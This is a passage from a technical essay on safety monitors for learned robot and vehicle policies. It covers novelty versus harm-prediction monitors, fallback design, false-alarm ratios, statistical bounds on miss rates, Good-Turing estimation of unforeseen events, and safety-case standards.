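The many alarms in harmless episodes have led some researchers to argue that novelty is the wrong target. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for image classifiers. The team simulated a perfect novelty detector by telling it whether each image came from the normal data. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on normal images. The detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a classifier still got 80% of artificially brightened images right, but a perfect novelty detector would have rejected every brightened image. The team concluded that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch.

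They could count errors easily because each image had a correct label. Control tasks have no such labels, so later work on robots has had to define errors by their consequences. *EqC* (2026) labels a run by whether the robot completes the task, and argues that a person should take over only when the policy is failing. This rule avoids penalising a robot that copes well with an unfamiliar scene. However, the rule would have recorded at least 12 of the heavy-box episodes as needing no intervention, because the arm still delivered the box after dropping it dangerously.

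Stating the harm directly avoids that mistake. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used a cart balancing a pole as an example. They called the system safe if, for 20 steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The safety margin is

margin = min over the 20 steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|)

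A positive margin means that the system stays within both limits. If the largest angle is 7 degrees and the largest distance from the centre is 1.2 units, the margin is the smaller of 5 and 1.2, which is 1.2. When the researchers changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, the cart's movements often became very improbable compared with normal data, but the margin stayed large. A novelty monitor would have raised needless alarms in those cases.

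Their own monitor predicts the next five states, calculates the margin, and raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error. It adjusts the allowance with the adaptive conformal method described earlier for thresholds.

The strongest reply is that predicting harm also requires a model, and an unforeseen event may make that model wrong. Lin's team tested their monitor on a small simulated racing car that steered using 21 laser distance measurements. When five of the measurements were missing, the monitor detected 56% of coming collisions. It detected 94% only after the team retrained the predictor on data from this fault. Such a monitor can therefore adapt, but the 56% is the better guide to how it performs when a fault first appears.

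The test was also easier than real operation because Lin and colleagues assumed that the monitor had error-free information about the car's state, the map and the obstacles. The fault therefore affected the policy but not the monitor. On the robot arm, a position sensor that froze while the box was slipping could make a harm predictor report a safe grip.

A monitor that looks five steps ahead can give at most five steps' warning. Steps differ in length between simulators, but the arm needed 10 to 20 of its own steps on average, so a harm predictor for the arm would have to look at least that far ahead. Predictions usually become less accurate the further ahead they go.

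Some harms aren't in the specification. The definition of a dangerous drop doesn't cover crushing the box or hitting somebody's hand, so a monitor that predicts only drops would miss both. Listing more harms helps, but the list may still be incomplete, as with lists of disturbances. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks for two kinds of failure, erratic actions and lack of progress, and acknowledges that these categories may not be exhaustive. A novelty monitor might detect an unlisted harm through its effect on the readings, but this isn't guaranteed.

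The critics are right that harm should be the standard for judging a monitor. But that is no reason to stop measuring novelty, because a novelty score needs no list of harms and no forecast of what an unfamiliar situation will lead to. Where builders can state a harm and stage it, labelled examples can help a lot. In simulation, a monitor that Shangguan and colleagues trained on labelled falls had a detection rate and a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 99.5%. Ten versions of FAIL-Detect, the novelty-based monitor by Xu and colleagues, raised an alarm in every run, so fewer than 40% of their alarms were correct. But the test falls were of the same kind as the training falls, so this comparison doesn't show which monitor would do better with an unforeseen event.

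A sensible design uses both and gives them different fallbacks. A predicted collision can justify an emergency stop, while novelty alone might justify slowing down or asking a person to look. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the same alarms to trigger the scripted recovery instead of a full reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but this still wasn't clearly better than leaving the policy alone. In one run by Shangguan's team, the object would have fallen after 0.86 seconds. Slowing the arm as the predicted risk rose let it finish in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. A gentle response is less suitable where harm follows within a few steps, as it did for Hopper.

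### What to report about timing and harm

Builders should name the fallback and report the results separately for each disturbance. For PEDM and the heavy box, the report might look like this:

| What to report | PEDM with the heavy box |
|---|---|
| Fallback | The motors stop |
| Harm without the monitor | 30 dangerous drops in 100 episodes |
| Harm that the fallback could prevent | 30 drops |
| Alarms early enough for the fallback | 13 |
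| Buffer time needed | 18.9 steps on average |
| Interventions on harmless novelty | 39 of 70 episodes |
| Interventions in normal operation | Count on fresh normal episodes |
| Harm with the monitor and fallback switched on | Run the whole system and count |

The last row is the most important. The 13 timely alarms are an estimate of the drops prevented, and only a run of the complete system can confirm that estimate. Such a run would also reveal any accidents the fallback causes, for instance by stopping the arm while it holds a box it can't grip securely.

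Testers should compare the buffer time in each episode with the time the fallback needs. Suppose the fallback always needs 16 steps, and a monitor warns 30 steps ahead in half of the episodes and 2 steps ahead in the other half. The average buffer is 16 steps, which looks just sufficient, but half of the alarms come too late.

Builders should also report how much harm the fallback would prevent if it took over equally often but at random. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) simulated a power grid run by a learned policy, which handed over to a conventional optimiser when a measure of uncertainty was high. With the fallback active in 75.8% of episodes, the system removed 94.0% of the excess cost from breaking the grid's limits in critical states. With a stricter threshold, the fallback was active in 61.5% of episodes and the system removed 88.0%.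 Random handovers at the same rates would have removed about 75.8% and 61.5% on average, so the monitor contributed roughly 18 percentage points in the first case and 26 in the second.

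## Estimate the risk that remains and update the monitor

PEDM raised the alarm in time for all 51 preventable drops of the large box. Its true miss rate is probably still above zero, because another 51 drops might include a miss. Builders need to know how high the miss rate could be after a test with no misses, and how much risk comes from events the test did not include.

### The rule of three

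Suppose a monitor misses a certain fault with probability p per episode, and the episodes are independent. The probability of catching it in all n test episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

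This is the rule of three. For 20 disturbed episodes without a miss, it gives a bound of 15%, and the exact formula gives 14%. For PEDM's 51 drops, the bound is about 6%. A bound of 1% requires 299 episodes without a miss, the same number as for false alarms. One miss in 20 episodes raises the bound from 14% to about 22%.

The bound applies only to the fault in the test: twenty clean episodes with a heavy box give no bound for a sphere.

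The episodes also have to be independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines this assumption for a monitor that allows or blocks each manoeuvre an automated car plans. It calculates the lowest confidence in the monitor that an assessor could justify after a run of correct decisions. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, this confidence rises at first as the run grows longer, then falls towards zero, because a very long run may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

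### Why testing cannot confirm extremely low failure rates

The same arithmetic applies to failures of a whole system in operation. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, confirming that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what an assessor should believe. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, then

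probability of another t hours without failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand clean hours therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system with that failure probability fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

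They also checked whether testers could extrapolate from how quickly engineers find and fix bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Both papers are about conventional software, but their arguments only involve counting failures, so they apply equally to a learned policy with a monitor. The limit on what testing can show depends on how much testing is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made this point in response to readers who took the papers to imply a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Fast computers have extended the limit by making it feasible to run many more simulated tests. The main doubt is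 then whether the test software is correct and can recognise a failure. For the robot arm, three million clean simulated episodes would give a bound of one failure in a million, but only for the conditions in the simulator.

Many systems don't need such high reliability. If the target is one dangerous drop in 10,000 episodes, the rule of three requires about 30,000 episodes without one. Ten arms that each complete 300 episodes a day would complete these in ten days, but ten days in one warehouse may include very little variety.

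### Can other evidence replace some of the testing?

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how this knowledge affects the amount of testing automated cars need. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If assessors use no other evidence, they need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that an automated car's death rate is no higher.

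Suppose the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method that Zhao and colleagues used, conservative Bayesian inference, assigns the other 10% in the least favourable way. It assumes that if the car misses this target, its death rate p is only just too high, which is the hardest case to rule out. After n miles without a death,

confidence ≈ θ/(θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn))

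where θ is the confidence before testing. The full calculation gives 69 million miles for θ = 0.9 and 476 million for θ = 0.1. Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the testing by three quarters, while weak prior evidence makes this method more demanding than the rule of three.

The result depends heavily on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is harder to justify for a novelty monitor, because the doubt is about events that the design review didn't consider. A motor too weak to injure anyone is better evidence, since it limits the harm whatever the cause.

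Engineers can also test components separately. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times, and a cautious estimate puts their miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about

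p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as many.

The assumption of independence is weak because, as Littlewood and Strigini had already objected, some situations are hard for every component, so components tend to fail together. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves conditions that blind two of the sensors at once. The combined failure probability is then about ten times higher, yet there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such case. An unforeseen event could easily cause this kind of joint failure. Builders who add a second monitor should therefore give it different sensors, and shouldn't multiply the two miss rates without evidence that the misses are independent.

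### How often will a new kind of event occur?

An operator with a log of past disturbances can estimate how often new kinds will appear. The method, Good–Turing estimation, came out of Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The operator sorts the n logged disturbances by kind and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once, f₁. Then

probability that the next disturbance is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

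If 12 of 1,000 logged disturbances are of kinds seen once, the estimate is 1.2%.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives a simple way to understand the formula. We can remove each disturbance from the log in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 999. For 12 of the 1,000 it doesn't, so 1.2% of the logged disturbances would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

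The estimate counts every kind of disturbance missing from the log, including faults that builders have simulated but never met, so the share that nobody has thought of should be smaller. If one episode in 10,000 contains a disturbance, new kinds will occur in about 1.2 episodes per million, and the monitor can't miss them more often than that. The estimate puts an upper limit on how often unforeseen events occur but doesn't measure how well the monitor detects them.

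It relies on several assumptions:

- The disturbances are independent and come from a distribution that stays the same. A new warehouse, a new season or a retrained policy can break this assumption.
- The log is complete, or at least every kind of disturbance is equally likely to enter it.
- The operator sorts disturbances consistently. If every weight of box counts as a separate kind, many more kinds will have occurred only once.

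In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show how much the choice of categories can matter. They started with 14 activities recorded by body-worn motion sensors, then split these into 78 states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. When they divided the data still more finely, about 95% of it fell into states with fewer than five recordings. Builders should fix the categories before they count, and separate two disturbances only if the monitor or the fallback might respond to them differently.

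*An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that small logs give unstable estimates. Even with 1,000 disturbances, chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 single occurrences instead of 12. A log of 20 disturbances in which every kind occurred at least twice would give an estimate of zero, but 20 disturbances are too few to support that estimate.

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the method also estimates only the total probability of all new kinds. The 1.2% might belong to a single kind or be spread over thousands. The method doesn't estimate how serious the next new kind will be either. All 12 kinds seen only once could have been harmless, and the next new kind could injure someone. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its consequences, but this isn't possible for events nobody has imagined.

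*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same estimate to fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many randomly generated inputs. Each distinct program behaviour counts as a species, as in ecology. If no input has caused an error so far, the first error will be a new species. The chance that the next input causes an error therefore can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new species, and Good–Turing estimates the latter. This limit covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. It also wouldn't apply directly to adaptive stress testing, where the search keeps changing the disturbances it tries.

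In automated driving, a fleet operator could sort logged traffic scenarios in the same way. Good–Turing doesn't require the operator to know how many kinds of scenario exist or how common each one is, which an operator facing unknown scenarios can't know. An alternative calculation, the coupon collector's problem, requires both. It gives the average number of observations needed to see every kind at least once, which is about 520 for 100 equally common kinds.

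### 111 false alarms for each real one

Rare disturbances also make most alarms false. Suppose one episode in 10,000 contains a disturbance, and the monitor detects 90% of disturbed episodes and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. In 10,000 episodes there will be, on average,

1 × 0.90 = 0.9 real alarms

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

That is about 111 false alarms for each real one. Perfect detection would improve the ratio only to 100 to 1. To make half of the alarms real, builders would have to reduce the false alarm rate to 0.009% per episode. Setting a threshold for that rate under the conformal rule takes at least 11,110 normal calibration episodes.

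On an arm that runs 1,000 episodes a day, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every 11 days. An operator who restarted the arm each time without looking would be right more than 99% of the time. People in that position are likely to stop checking, and the monitor then offers little protection even though its detection rate hasn't changed. If the fallback depends on an operator, the detection rate in a safety argument should therefore include the chance that the operator responds correctly.

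The ratio also limits how disruptive the fallback can be. If a stop always prevents the harm, stopping is worthwhile only when an accident would be worse than about 111 needless stops. If each stop loses a minute of work, the accident must be worse than losing about two hours of work. If each stop ruins a batch of medicine, it must be worse than losing about 111 batches.

One solution is to respond in two stages. The first alarm slows the arm, and a second check, preferably with a different sensor, determines whether to stop it and call someone. Suppose the second check confirms 95% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. The operator then gets about six false alarms for each real one instead of 111. But the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 85.5%, and the second check takes time that the fallback may need.

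### What safety standards accept as evidence

Testing can't show that a list of hazards is complete, so the standards require an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under ISO 21448, which covers driving functions that work as built but aren't good enough, developers first set acceptance criteria for the risk. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), they must modify the system whenever a later step leaves the risk above those criteria.

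The current edition requires the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario to be "sufficiently small". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that this edition suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but does not prescribe one.

Werling and colleagues criticise the standard for being vague about how to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into targets for its components. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification that adapts the road vehicle standards to AI, doesn't explain how to do this, because it assumes that developers already have the component targets. A developer can therefore follow both documents without learning what miss rate is acceptable for a monitor.

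UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), focuses on the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues stress that the safety case's claims hold only within the operating conditions it defines, and that operators must maintain the safety case for as long as the system is in use.

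Haider and colleagues propose five steps for arguing that a monitor makes a learned policy safer. Developers define the operating conditions, work out how unknown events could show up in the data, design a detector for those effects, choose its threshold, and choose the fallback. For the robot arm, the list of channels described earlier could serve as the second step.

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, doubt that components built into a system can do much about unknown unknowns, because they are based only on what their designers knew. They recommend observing the system after release and improving it. This is sound advice, but observation helps only after an event has happened once. A monitor might limit the harm the first time, even if nobody can estimate how likely that is.

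The wording of a safety case should keep measured rates apart from assumptions. "The monitor detects 95% of unforeseen events" is a claim that no evidence could support before those events occur. For a particular version of the policy and monitor, under stated conditions, the arm's builders could instead write (with invented results):

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 1% of normal episodes raise a false alarm, with 95% confidence | No alarms in 299 fresh normal episodes |
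| The monitor misses at most 14% of episodes with a box twenty times heavier, with 95% confidence | No misses in 20 simulated episodes |
| About 1.2% of disturbances will be of kinds not yet in the log | 12 of 1,000 logged disturbances were of kinds seen once |
| The risk estimate counts every disturbance of a new kind as missed | An assumption, since no test can measure this rate |

These claims give a rough estimate of the remaining risk. Suppose again that one episode in 10,000 contains a disturbance, and that the builders have tested every logged kind 20 times without a miss. Per million episodes, the monitor could then miss about 13.8 disturbances of known kinds and 1.2 of new kinds. The first figure is high mainly because each known kind has had so few tests. With 299 tests of each kind and no misses, it would fall to about 1.0, and new kinds would make up the larger part of the estimate.

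The figures are for missed disturbances, only some of which would cause harm. They also depend on simulated faults behaving like real ones and on the log being complete.

### Update the monitor after each event

An unforeseen event becomes a known unknown once it has happened and someone has described it. Operators can take advantage of this with a regular procedure:

1. Record the sensor readings, actions, scores, time stamps and software versions for every episode, including those without an alarm.
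2. Review every alarm, accident and near miss. A near miss might be an episode in which the box slipped in the gripper but didn't fall.
3. Decide whether each alarm was correct and whether the monitor missed anything, then label the event with its kind and its consequences.
4. Reproduce the event in a simulator or under controlled conditions, at several sizes and starting times, and add it to the permanent tests.
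5. Correct the policy, the monitor or the fallback, or restrict where the system may operate.
6. Set the threshold again with fresh normal runs, repeat all the tests and update the safety case.

The third step is difficult when the fallback has taken over, because nobody sees how the episode would have ended. For automated cars, Salako and Muhammad recommend using data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The reconstruction depends on the simulator, and other road users might have reacted differently, so reviewers should record how certain they are of each label.

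They also show why the log should distinguish misses from false alarms. In their example, a monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one error. If the assessor knows which type of error it was, recovering the lost confidence can take about 10¹³ further correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred would require roughly a thousandth as many. The less detailed log makes the monitor look better because it doesn't show whether the error was of a type that a good monitor would almost never make, which would be strong evidence of a bad one. A robot arm will never make anywhere near this many decisions, but recording the type of error takes very little effort.

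Any change to the policy requires the sixth step, because it also changes the normal scores. Since a correction can introduce a new fault, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the version tested.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how partial credit for an older version might work. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the requirement described above. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) likewise gives partial weight to evidence from a previous operating environment.

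### Why silent misses rarely enter the log

If operators review only alarms and accidents, they won't notice disturbances that the monitor misses and that cause no visible harm. The log will then contain mainly the kinds of event the monitor can already detect, which distorts the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose 1,000 disturbances occur, of which 900 are of familiar kinds and 100 are one-off events, each of a different kind. The monitor detects 90% of the familiar disturbances and 10% of the one-off events, and only detected disturbances enter the log. The log contains 810 familiar disturbances and 10 one-off events, so the estimate is 10/820, or 1.2%. The complete record would have given 100/1,000, or 10%. New kinds of event appear rarer as the monitor gets worse at detecting them.

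Reviewing random episodes without alarms is the fairest check, because it doesn't depend on the score, but it is very inefficient when disturbances are rare. If one episode in 10,000 contains a disturbance and the monitor misses 10% of disturbances, it misses one per 100,000 episodes on average. Reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding a miss.

A targeted review can find more. Operators can look at episodes that took unusually long, damaged boxes and complaints from people working near the arm. They can also review episodes whose scores were just below the threshold, although this wouldn't reveal a sensor frozen at its mean, which may produce the lowest scores. An extra camera or force sensor that the monitor doesn't use is more likely to reveal such a fault. Operators can also run a different type of detector on the recordings overnight, when false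 alarms don't stop the arm and the detector can be slow.

Operators should record how they found each event. Events from the random review can help estimate how often the monitor misses disturbances, because every episode without an alarm was equally likely to be selected. Events from the targeted review are useful as new tests, but their number depends on where the reviewers looked.
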